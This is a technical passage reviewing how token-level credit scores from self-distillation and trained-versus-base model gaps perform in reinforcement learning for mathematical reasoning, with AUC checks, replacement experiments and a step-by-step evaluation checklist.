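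### What a chance-level AUC doesn't prove

The AIME result doesn't establish that the token scores are wrong, although Nguyen and colleagues infer this on the grounds that accurate scores would have to separate whole responses. True advantages add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start, so within a question they separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly. But Nguyen and colleagues' own condition lets the scale differ between positions, which can hide the separation.

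Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. It first makes 100 choices of wording, each of which moves that chance up or down by 0.1 percentage points, and then one choice that determines whether the answer is right. That last choice has an advantage of about +0.5 or −0.5. Suppose also that its score equals its advantage, and that each wording choice scores +1 or −1, matching the sign of its advantage. The wording scores dominate the total, so the total separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only about 0.54. Training on these scores would be inefficient, even though every score has the correct sign.

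Bounding and averaging lose information too. The formula that limited the AIME adjustments to 0.5 turns a centred score of 0.6 into 0.42 and a score of 5 into 0.50, so a decisive token gets only slightly more weight than a mildly favoured one. Averaging then shrinks that token's contribution further in a long response. Summing avoids this, but any constant offset in the token scores adds up as the response gets longer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no weighted sum with non-negative weights avoids both problems at every length.

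A chance-level AUC is still a strong warning. The score, in the form training would use, failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on AIME, and the five training runs confirmed the warning.

### Negative averages

A negative average gap is much weaker evidence, because on a model's own text the average one-sided gap is −KL(Q‖P), where P has the hint and Q doesn't. Even an excellent hint fixed in advance can't make this average positive. Across 18 checkpoints, the one-sided gap averaged −0.033 per token in correct responses and −0.050 in incorrect ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the negative average in correct responses that the signal points in the wrong direction for them.

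Correct responses alone can have a positive average, but they needn't. An identity in the paper's appendix gives, for the summed gap,

average over correct responses = log [P(correct) / Q(correct)] − KL(Q‖P among correct responses).

Suppose a hint raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 80%, which makes the first term 0.69. If the hint also changes how the model writes correct solutions, by 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, the second term is 10. The average is then −9.3, even though the hint doubled the model's success rate.

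The AIME explanations described the responses they were used to score, so this rule doesn't strictly apply to them, and a positive average was possible. The difference between correct and incorrect responses is more informative than the sign, and correct responses scored only 0.017 higher per token. In a separate audit, more than 99% of both correct and incorrect responses had a negative total, and the AUC was 0.512.

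### Feedback written about another response

Another problem is that when feedback describes a particular response, the gap may measure how well the response matches that description. On AIME, the judge also had information on whether each response was correct, so the wording of its feedback could reveal this.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) explains what can go wrong in a related method, in which a model uses privileged context to predict the final reward. Given the preceding text, that context must not depend on the token the model wrote next. Other responses to the same question are allowed. When the context included the whole response and its reward, the prediction error in training fell to zero, but the resulting token scores were uncorrelated with those from a valid context.

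Nguyen and colleagues address this problem with cross-fitting. They randomly split the responses to each problem into two groups and score each response using feedback written about a response in the other group. One version of this feedback hides selected values, and another contrasts correct with incorrect facts.

| Feedback | AUC, pooled | AUC, adjusted for length | AUC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
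| About the same response | 0.588 | 0.551 | 0.609 |
| About another response, values hidden | 0.512 | 0.485 | 0.516 |
| About another response, correct and incorrect facts | 0.416 | 0.446 | 0.587 |

Feedback about the same response slightly separated correct from incorrect responses. With hidden values, this separation almost disappeared when the feedback came from elsewhere, as one would expect if it had depended on self-description or a leaked verdict. In the last row, incorrect responses score higher when all problems are pooled, but correct ones score higher within each problem, so the pooled AUC probably reflects differences between problems.

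Cross-fitting makes the feedback independent but not necessarily correct. If the other response is option 1 nine times out of ten and the feedback rewards agreement with it, training will favour option 1 even if option 0 is the right answer.

### Worked solutions from other problems

A training gain doesn't show that a score gave accurate credit. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase et al., 2026) repeated self-distillation with the solution to a different problem in the scoring prompt, and told the scoring model that this solution wasn't a hint. Across three competitions, Qwen3-8B averaged 20.4% before training, 31.1% after training with each problem's own solution, and 41.4% with solutions to other problems. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two kinds of training gave about equal results.

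They tested more contexts with Qwen3-4B. The table averages its scores over the same competitions.

| Context for the scoring model | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.7% |
| Solution to the same problem | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| One fixed algebra solution | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6% |
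| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| Final answer to the same problem | 15.3% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| No added information | 0.8% |

A corrupted solution to an unrelated problem can't identify the right answer, so the gain must have come from some other effect of the context, such as the form of reasoning it encourages. This is consistent with *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, which finds that most affected tokens shift in the same direction whether the prompt declares the response correct or incorrect. Each condition in the training experiment had only one run, so differences of a few points mean little. But the physics and 1 + 1 contexts failed, which suggests that the kind of example matters. Training with the final answer as context left the model worse than no training, even though that sort of context gave high AUCs in the other studies.

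The solution itself may still help. Zhang and colleagues compared six kinds of reference with training that used none. For Qwen3-1.7B, a polished solution added 1.3 points, but the effect wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. For SmolLM3-3B, a complete trace added 2.0 points halfway through training.

### Running the check

1. Sample several responses per question from the model to be trained, with the settings that training will use, and keep the questions with both correct and incorrect responses.
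2. Compute the token scores exactly as training will, but leave the outcome out. Average them over each response.
3. Calculate the AUC pooled, adjusted for length, and within each question. For the error margins, resample whole questions, because responses to the same question aren't independent. Even with 100 correct and 100 incorrect independent responses, the margin at chance level is about 0.08 either way.
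4. Repeat the calculation with a solution to another problem in the prompt, and again without the tokens of the final answer. If the feedback describes individual responses, repeat it with feedback about other responses.

| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Near 0.5 within questions, with a narrow margin | Don't train on the score yet. Look at the raw gaps and the sum to see whether clamping or averaging hid a signal. |
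| Clearly below 0.5 within questions | The score favours incorrect responses. Check for a sign error or a style effect. |
| High when pooled, near 0.5 within questions | The score mostly reflects which questions are easy. |
| High until adjusted for length | The score may only measure length. |
| Equally high with a solution to another problem | The privileged information isn't responsible for the separation. |
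| High only with the final answer's tokens included | The score repeats the checker's verdict and adds little about the reasoning. |
| High only with feedback about the same response | The score may reflect self-description or a leaked verdict. |
| High in every version | Worth a small training run against outcome-only training. The score may still favour the wrong tokens within a response. |

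## Checking whether large gaps fall on the tokens that matter

A score that separates right answers from wrong ones across whole responses can still reward the wrong tokens within them. To test individual tokens, researchers have to change a token, or change how training handles it, and measure the effect on the answers. The results depend on which two variants are compared. When they are a model before and after reinforcement learning, replacing the tokens that have large negative gaps recovers nearly all of the improvement from that training. When they are one model under two prompts, large gaps often fall on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and the sign of a gap can be unreliable for judging whether the token helps the answer.

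### Replacing a tenth of a base model's tokens

The best evidence that large gaps matter comes from *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. The Qwen Pilot Team took three models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, together with the base models they started from. Each base model wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, with some help from its trained version:

1. The base model draws the next token.
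2. A rule decides whether to keep it.
3. If the rule rejects the token, the trained model draws one for that position instead.
4. The base model continues from the resulting text.

The signed-gap rule rejects a token if its log-likelihood gap is below a threshold such as −0.5, which means the trained model gives it less than 61% of the probability the base model does.

| Trained model | Its own accuracy | Base model with replacements | Tokens replaced |
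|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 52.6% | 52.0% | 8.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 46.2% | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | 54.6% | 53.7% | 5.4% |

The team also tried replacing tokens where the KL divergence between the models was high, or where the base model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) was. Both rules eventually matched the trained models but needed more replacements. KL divergence did better than entropy, and random replacement did much worse than either. But random replacement is a weak control, because the two models agree at most positions, so replacing a token at a random position usually changes nothing.

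KL divergence is a fairer comparison, but the sign helps. In the running example, the base model draws token B 70% of the time and token A 30%. The KL rule depends only on the position, so it replaces whichever token is drawn. The signed rule replaces only B and keeps A, which the trained model favours.

However, the signed rule also makes token A more likely than the trained model does. It keeps every A and replaces each B with a fresh draw from P, which is A 60% of the time. Token A therefore ends up with a probability of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%, compared with exactly 60% under both the trained model and the KL rule. Some of the signed rule's efficiency may come from this overshoot rather than from a better choice of tokens.

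Deliberately overshooting helped a little. At the selected positions, the team drew tokens from a distribution proportional to P × (P/Q)^γ, with γ at 0.05 or 0.1. With the best settings, accuracy reached 55.4%, 47.5% and 55.8%, 1 to 3 points above the trained models, but the team chose those settings on the same 30 problems. With settings tuned the same way, the method also beat plain replacement on 272 undergraduate science problems.

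Two training experiments suggest that unlikely tokens, where the largest positive gaps tend to fall, are worth keeping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned substantially less when its sampling during training was limited to the most likely tokens making up 95% of the probability at each position. Giving unlikely tokens up to 20% more credit raised its average accuracy on three competitions from 42.1% to 43.8%. These results are a reason for caution about plausibility cut-offs, which remove rare tokens whether or not they are useful.

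The replacement experiment is limited evidence for token rewards. It tests only tokens that the trained model makes less likely, so it doesn't support using the absolute gap or large positive gaps as rewards. It changes many tokens in each response, so it doesn't measure the value of any single token. It also needs a model that has finished training, so it can't provide credit during that training. The gap could still help to train a different model. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) rewards a student with the gap between a trained teacher and the teacher's base model, and argues that this gap tracks correct reasoning better than the usual one between teacher and student.

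### Contexts that supply what the model should learn

Large gaps between prompted variants can also fall on the tokens that matter, if the context directly supplies what the model needs to learn. In *EDGE-OPD* (2026), the scoring prompt gives the model a new identity, and the goal of training is for the model to keep that identity without the prompt. *EDGE-OPD* compared training only on tokens with large positive gaps, negative gaps or near-zero gaps. The model learned the identity only from the tokens with large positive gaps. It also had to produce the new name in some of its practice responses, because a gap can only reinforce tokens that appear in the text.

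The same masking worked badly in mathematics, where the context was a reasoning trace containing the answer. Large positive gaps could then fall on the answer or on tokens that committed to it too early. Training on tokens with negative gaps did worse than other choices, and training on tokens with near-zero gaps changed the model little. The difference makes sense because a model can adopt a name by repeating it from the prompt, but has to work out the solution to a problem itself.

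Feedback that points to an error can also produce large gaps on the relevant tokens. Gensyn, an AI company, shows examples in which a model rescores a faulty program or mathematics solution after reading feedback on it. The gaps are close to zero over most of the text and peak around the bug or the wrong step. These examples don't measure how often the gaps miss the error, but they agree with the earlier SDPO example, in which the feedback "Don't include n" produced a large gap at the end of a range.

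Safety training falls in between. *EOPSA* (2026), a self-distillation method for safety, categorizes the tokens on which its two model variants diverge. Safety-critical words make up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the total KL divergence, so their average divergence is about 2.3 times that of the others. The size of the gap is therefore informative about which tokens matter, although just over half of the divergence falls on tokens unrelated to safety.

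Even function words can reflect a difference in behaviour. *Imprinting* (2026) compares a teacher model that accepts harmful requests with one that avoids them, and studies "divergence tokens", the roughly 2% of positions where the teachers' choices differ. Under a strict definition, function words were 2.2 times as likely as the average token to be divergence tokens for the harm-avoiding teacher, while content words were 0.8 times as likely. These counts show where the teachers differ, but testing whether those tokens pass the behaviour on to a student requires a masking experiment like the one in *EDGE-OPD*.

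### Telling a model that the same response is right and wrong

If a gap reflects whether a token contributes to success, it should depend on whether the model thinks the response succeeded. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* tests this on 400 solutions, four for each of 100 mathematics problems. He, Wu and Wang scored the same text of each solution three times. One pass had no added prompt. Another added a prompt that praised the solution as "absolutely wonderful" and said that a checker had found it correct. The third added a prompt that said the solution was incorrect and condemned it equally strongly.

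Between 82% and 85% of tokens shifted by less than 0.05 under both added prompts. Another 8% to 10% shifted by more than that under both, and 91% to 96% of these shifted in the same direction, even though the prompts had opposite meanings.

This is a serious problem for the Bayesian interpretation of the gap. Under posterior compatibility, a token that becomes more likely after "correct" must become less likely after "incorrect", so it fails wherever both prompts raise a token's probability or both lower it. Unlike the earlier test with four answer letters, this one covers tokens throughout the response.

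He, Wu and Wang repeated the comparison with three milder pairs of prompts and looked at the whole vocabulary instead of only the tokens in the text. The table covers vocabulary entries whose probability changed noticeably under the favourable prompt. Entries not counted in the first two columns changed noticeably only under that prompt. The last column gives the average share of the total change common to both prompts. All figures are for Qwen3-1.7B.

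| What the two prompts say | Same direction | Opposite direction | Change in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution is wonderful / terrible | 77–79% | 13–15% | 58% |
| The right answer is correct / incorrect | 72–76% | 11–14% | 64% |
| The solution is correct / incorrect, in plain words | 89–92% | 5–6% | 79% |
| A correct / an incorrect reference solution | 64–65% | 19–21% | 53% |

Plain verdicts had even more in common, so the extravagant wording isn't the cause. Reference solutions had the least in common, probably because they differ in their mathematics as well as their verdicts.

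The result is evidence mainly against one-sided gaps, because the two-sided gap that Pan and colleagues use subtracts the common part. The remainder could be useful, but this test doesn't show whether it is.

### Why connecting words score high and digits score low

In the rescored solutions, large shifts fell mostly on full stops, commas and words such as "The", "So", "But", "Let" and "Therefore". Near-zero shifts fell mostly on digits and operators. Frequent tokens dominate such counts, but the rates follow the same pattern. After the favourable prompt, the shift was large (above 0.1) for 38% of occurrences of "But", 16% of "The" and 1% of "1", counting only occurrences where the shift was either large or near zero (below 0.01).

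Other studies agree. *Calibrating Teacher--Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how often each token has a significant gap when it appears. The rate is nearly ten times higher for the top words than for the lowest tokens, which are mostly numbers and notation. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that divergence falls on punctuation, "the", "Let" and "So", and that selecting positions by entropy instead brings no consistent benefit.

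These lists don't show that the gap is wrong, because a digit can be essential to an answer and still deserve almost no credit. The advantage of a token v at a point s is

(1 − M(v | s)) × (success rate after v − average success rate after the alternatives).

Suppose a model has written "12 × 12 = 14" and gives the next digit, 4, a probability of 0.999. Any other digit would cut the chance of success from 90% to 10%. The advantage of the 4 is only 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, because the model was almost certain to write it anyway. A score near zero is right for training, but it would badly understate how much the answer depends on that digit.

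*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) supports this explanation. When a student is very confident in a token, the teacher usually is too, so the gap is close to zero. In controlled training runs, these tokens contributed no effective learning signal, largely regardless of their advantages.

Connecting words appear where the model still has a choice, so they can have large advantages, but they can also be interchangeable. We can't tell these cases apart from a list of words.

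### Training with large gaps

Training experiments test the sign of the gap more directly. He, Wu and Wang modified GRPO so that, for tokens with large gaps, the sign of the gap determined whether the token was rewarded or penalised, instead of the outcome. The gap was the difference in a token's log-likelihood between the model with and without the correct answer in its prompt. They penalised a token with a large negative gap even in a correct response, and rewarded one with a large positive gap even in an incorrect response.

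Training runs with thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 reversed the direction for only about 5%, 3% and 1.5% of tokens, respectively. All three collapsed within about 30 updates. The reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero, and the models repeated sentences beginning with "The" until they reached the length limit. In the rescoring test, "The" had a large positive shift almost twice as often as a large negative one, and the answer prompt showed a similar imbalance. Training kept making the word more likely, and each repetition made further repetition more likely.

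The collapse shows that the sign is unsafe when it overrides the outcome, but the method also treats a gap of 0.21 the same as a gap of 5. Ordinary self-distillation, in which the updates shrink as the model approaches its target, didn't collapse in the same experiments, though it left both models slightly worse than before training.

Their own method, CSCR (Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation), keeps the direction from the outcome and gives less credit to tokens with large gaps. A token's sensitivity s is the larger of its two absolute shifts under the praising and condemning prompts. Its weight is 1 if s is below 0.05, and otherwise

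w = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − e^(−10(s − 0.05))).

A sensitivity of 0.15 gives a weight of 0.87, and the weight never falls below 0.8. CSCR divides the weights by their average so that the response keeps the same total credit, then multiplies each token's GRPO advantage by the result. Since only 15% to 18% of tokens are sensitive, this division raises the weights of the other tokens by at most about 4%.

The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 and average accuracy over five sets of competition problems. Except for CSCR, the methods that use privileged context received only the final answer.

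| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B, average | Qwen3-4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 47.7% | 69.6% |
| GRPO | 36.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| OPSD | 34.2% | 46.7% | 68.7% |
| RLSD | 35.1% | 48.7% | 69.3% |
| RLCSD | 37.2% | 49.5% | 71.5% |
| CSCR | 43.6% | 53.7% | 73.3% |

CSCR did best on every test, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change in credit. It isn't clear that giving sensitive tokens *less* credit is the reason, because raising the same tokens' weights towards 1.2 also beat GRPO, though by less. Giving the reduced weights to randomly chosen tokens would show how much the selection contributes.

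With stronger reductions, to a minimum weight of 0.5 or zero, the reward approached zero and responses shrank to about 6,000 and 2,000 tokens, respectively. He, Wu and Wang explain that connecting words, though less informative, still hold long reasoning together. Concentrating credit on interchangeable wording may therefore be a poor choice, but a model still needs some training signal there.

### When the context makes second thoughts unnecessary

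A gap can also penalise a token that helps the model being trained, because the scoring variant doesn't need that token. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that write long reasoning before they answer. They trained five of these models to match the predictions each one made when its prompt included a full solution. Each model's average score across three mathematics competitions fell, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points.

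To separate the effect of the solution from that of distillation, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, which was given the solution in some runs but not in others.

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Qwen3-8B without the solution | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |
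| Qwen3-1.7B with the solution | 30.8% | – |

Giving the same teacher the solution changed its effect from helpful to harmful, and its token scores changed similarly. On the same fixed responses, the scores rewarded words such as "wait" and "but" when the teacher did not have the solution, and penalised them when it did. In one response that reached the correct answer, "but" had a gap of −12.7, meaning that the teacher with the solution gave it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did.

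The harm appeared mainly when the models could think at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones or better, but their advantage disappeared or reversed at 32,000 tokens and above. The 4,096-token limit on training responses does not seem to explain this, because the uninformed teacher improved the student under the same limit. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it a full solution. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training and back on for the test, Qwen3-4B kept its original accuracy.

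They also measured the share of positions that were open choices, where the scoring model's most likely token had a probability below 0.25. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, including a full solution in the prompt cut the typical share from about 8.3% to 3.5%. For a version without long reasoning, the share stayed near 6%.

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that losing words like "wait" caused the fall in accuracy. Losing them could instead be a symptom of other changes in how the model reasons. A more direct test would be to exclude only those words from the training loss and check whether accuracy recovers. They report that a recent version of OPSD leaves such words out of its token-level feedback to keep training stable.

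### Why trained and prompted pairs disagree

The gap for "wait" has opposite signs in the two kinds of pair. The Qwen Pilot Team found that reinforcement learning had made words such as "wait", "think", "combine" and "simplify" much more likely. But a solution in the prompt makes "wait" less likely.

Both signs can accurately describe the variants. Suppose a model has made a mistake, and writing "Wait" would raise its chance of success from 10% to 40%. Reinforcement learning on answers will tend to make "Wait" more likely there. If the solution is in the prompt, however, the model will probably finish correctly with or without "Wait", so it may write the word with a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.20, which gives a gap of −2.3. That gap correctly describes a model that can see the solution, but the action value depends on how the model in training would continue without seeing it.

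A trained pair avoids this mismatch because neither variant has the solution, and the difference between them comes from a reward for successful answers. This is also why the pair's summed gap can work as an implicit reward. The token scores may still be poor, since training can also favour superficial features that happen to accompany correct answers.

The studies also used different tests. The Qwen Pilot Team changed tokens as a model was writing and counted correct answers, whereas much of the evidence against prompted pairs comes from rescoring fixed text. Rescoring can show that the sign of a gap is unreliable, but it can't show how the text would have continued after a different token.

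*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examines programs that a model wrote, focusing on the token in each where the model's predictions with and without feedback differed most. In 45% to 71% of cases, that token had nothing to do with the program's logic (it was in a comment, for example). A judge named it as the main cause of failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases. These tokens can still affect the rest of the program, since even a comment, which doesn't run, can change the code that the model writes next.

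However, the informed model's continuation after a large gap isn't always worth learning. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) kept the student's token wherever the absolute gap was at least 2 and let the informed model continue from there. The continuations introduced shortcuts more often than corrections, and some mentioned the reasoning outline in the informed model's prompt, which the student would never see.

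### Testing individual tokens

**Resampling from a token** is the most direct way to measure its advantage. The model finishes the response many times from the point just before the token, half the time with the original token and half with alternatives drawn from the model's own probabilities. The difference in success rates, multiplied by one minus the original token's probability, estimates its advantage. The original token needs fresh continuations too, because a failed response may succeed on a second attempt even with the same token.

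Individual estimates are noisy. With 32 continuations on each side and a success rate near 50%, the difference has a margin of error of about 25 points. Testing 50 tokens with large gaps and 50 with small ones would take 6,400 continuations and reduce the margin for each group's average to about 3.5 points. To test the signed gap, one can multiply each difference by the sign of the token's gap before averaging. A positive average then means the signs are helpful. Averaging absolute differences instead would give about 10 points even if no token had any effect. To test the absolute gap, one can average the squared differences and subtract the amount expected from sampling noise.

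The two groups should also be similar in entropy. Large gaps tend to occur where the model is uncertain, and large advantages are possible only there. Without this control, the gap could appear to add information that entropy already provides. In one of the runs by Nguyen and colleagues, the most uncertain tenth of tokens received more than half of the credit.

**Replacing tokens during generation**, as the Qwen Pilot Team did, tests a rule for selecting tokens rather than a single token. Both models must process every position, and each threshold needs its own set of responses, which comes to 960 for 30 problems with 32 responses each. A good control replaces the same number of tokens at positions with similar divergence, but selects them without using the sign.

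**Masking part of the text** needs no new responses. It hides a token or passage from the model and measures how much the log-probability of the correct final answer falls. Each hidden piece takes one forward pass, so testing 100 passages takes 100 passes, and testing every token of a 23,000-token response takes 23,000. But masking measures how much the answer depends on the text as written, not advantage. It would give the last digit of "144" a high score if the answer relied on it. It can also miss an important step whose result appears again later, and hiding text may disrupt the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the text's importance.

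**Masking part of the training loss** directly tests whether the gaps work as rewards. It compares separate copies of the model trained on tokens with large gaps, tokens with small gaps and randomly chosen tokens, with the same number of tokens and total credit in each case. This takes at least one training run per group, and more to measure the variation between runs, so it is best kept for scores that have passed a test that needs less compute.
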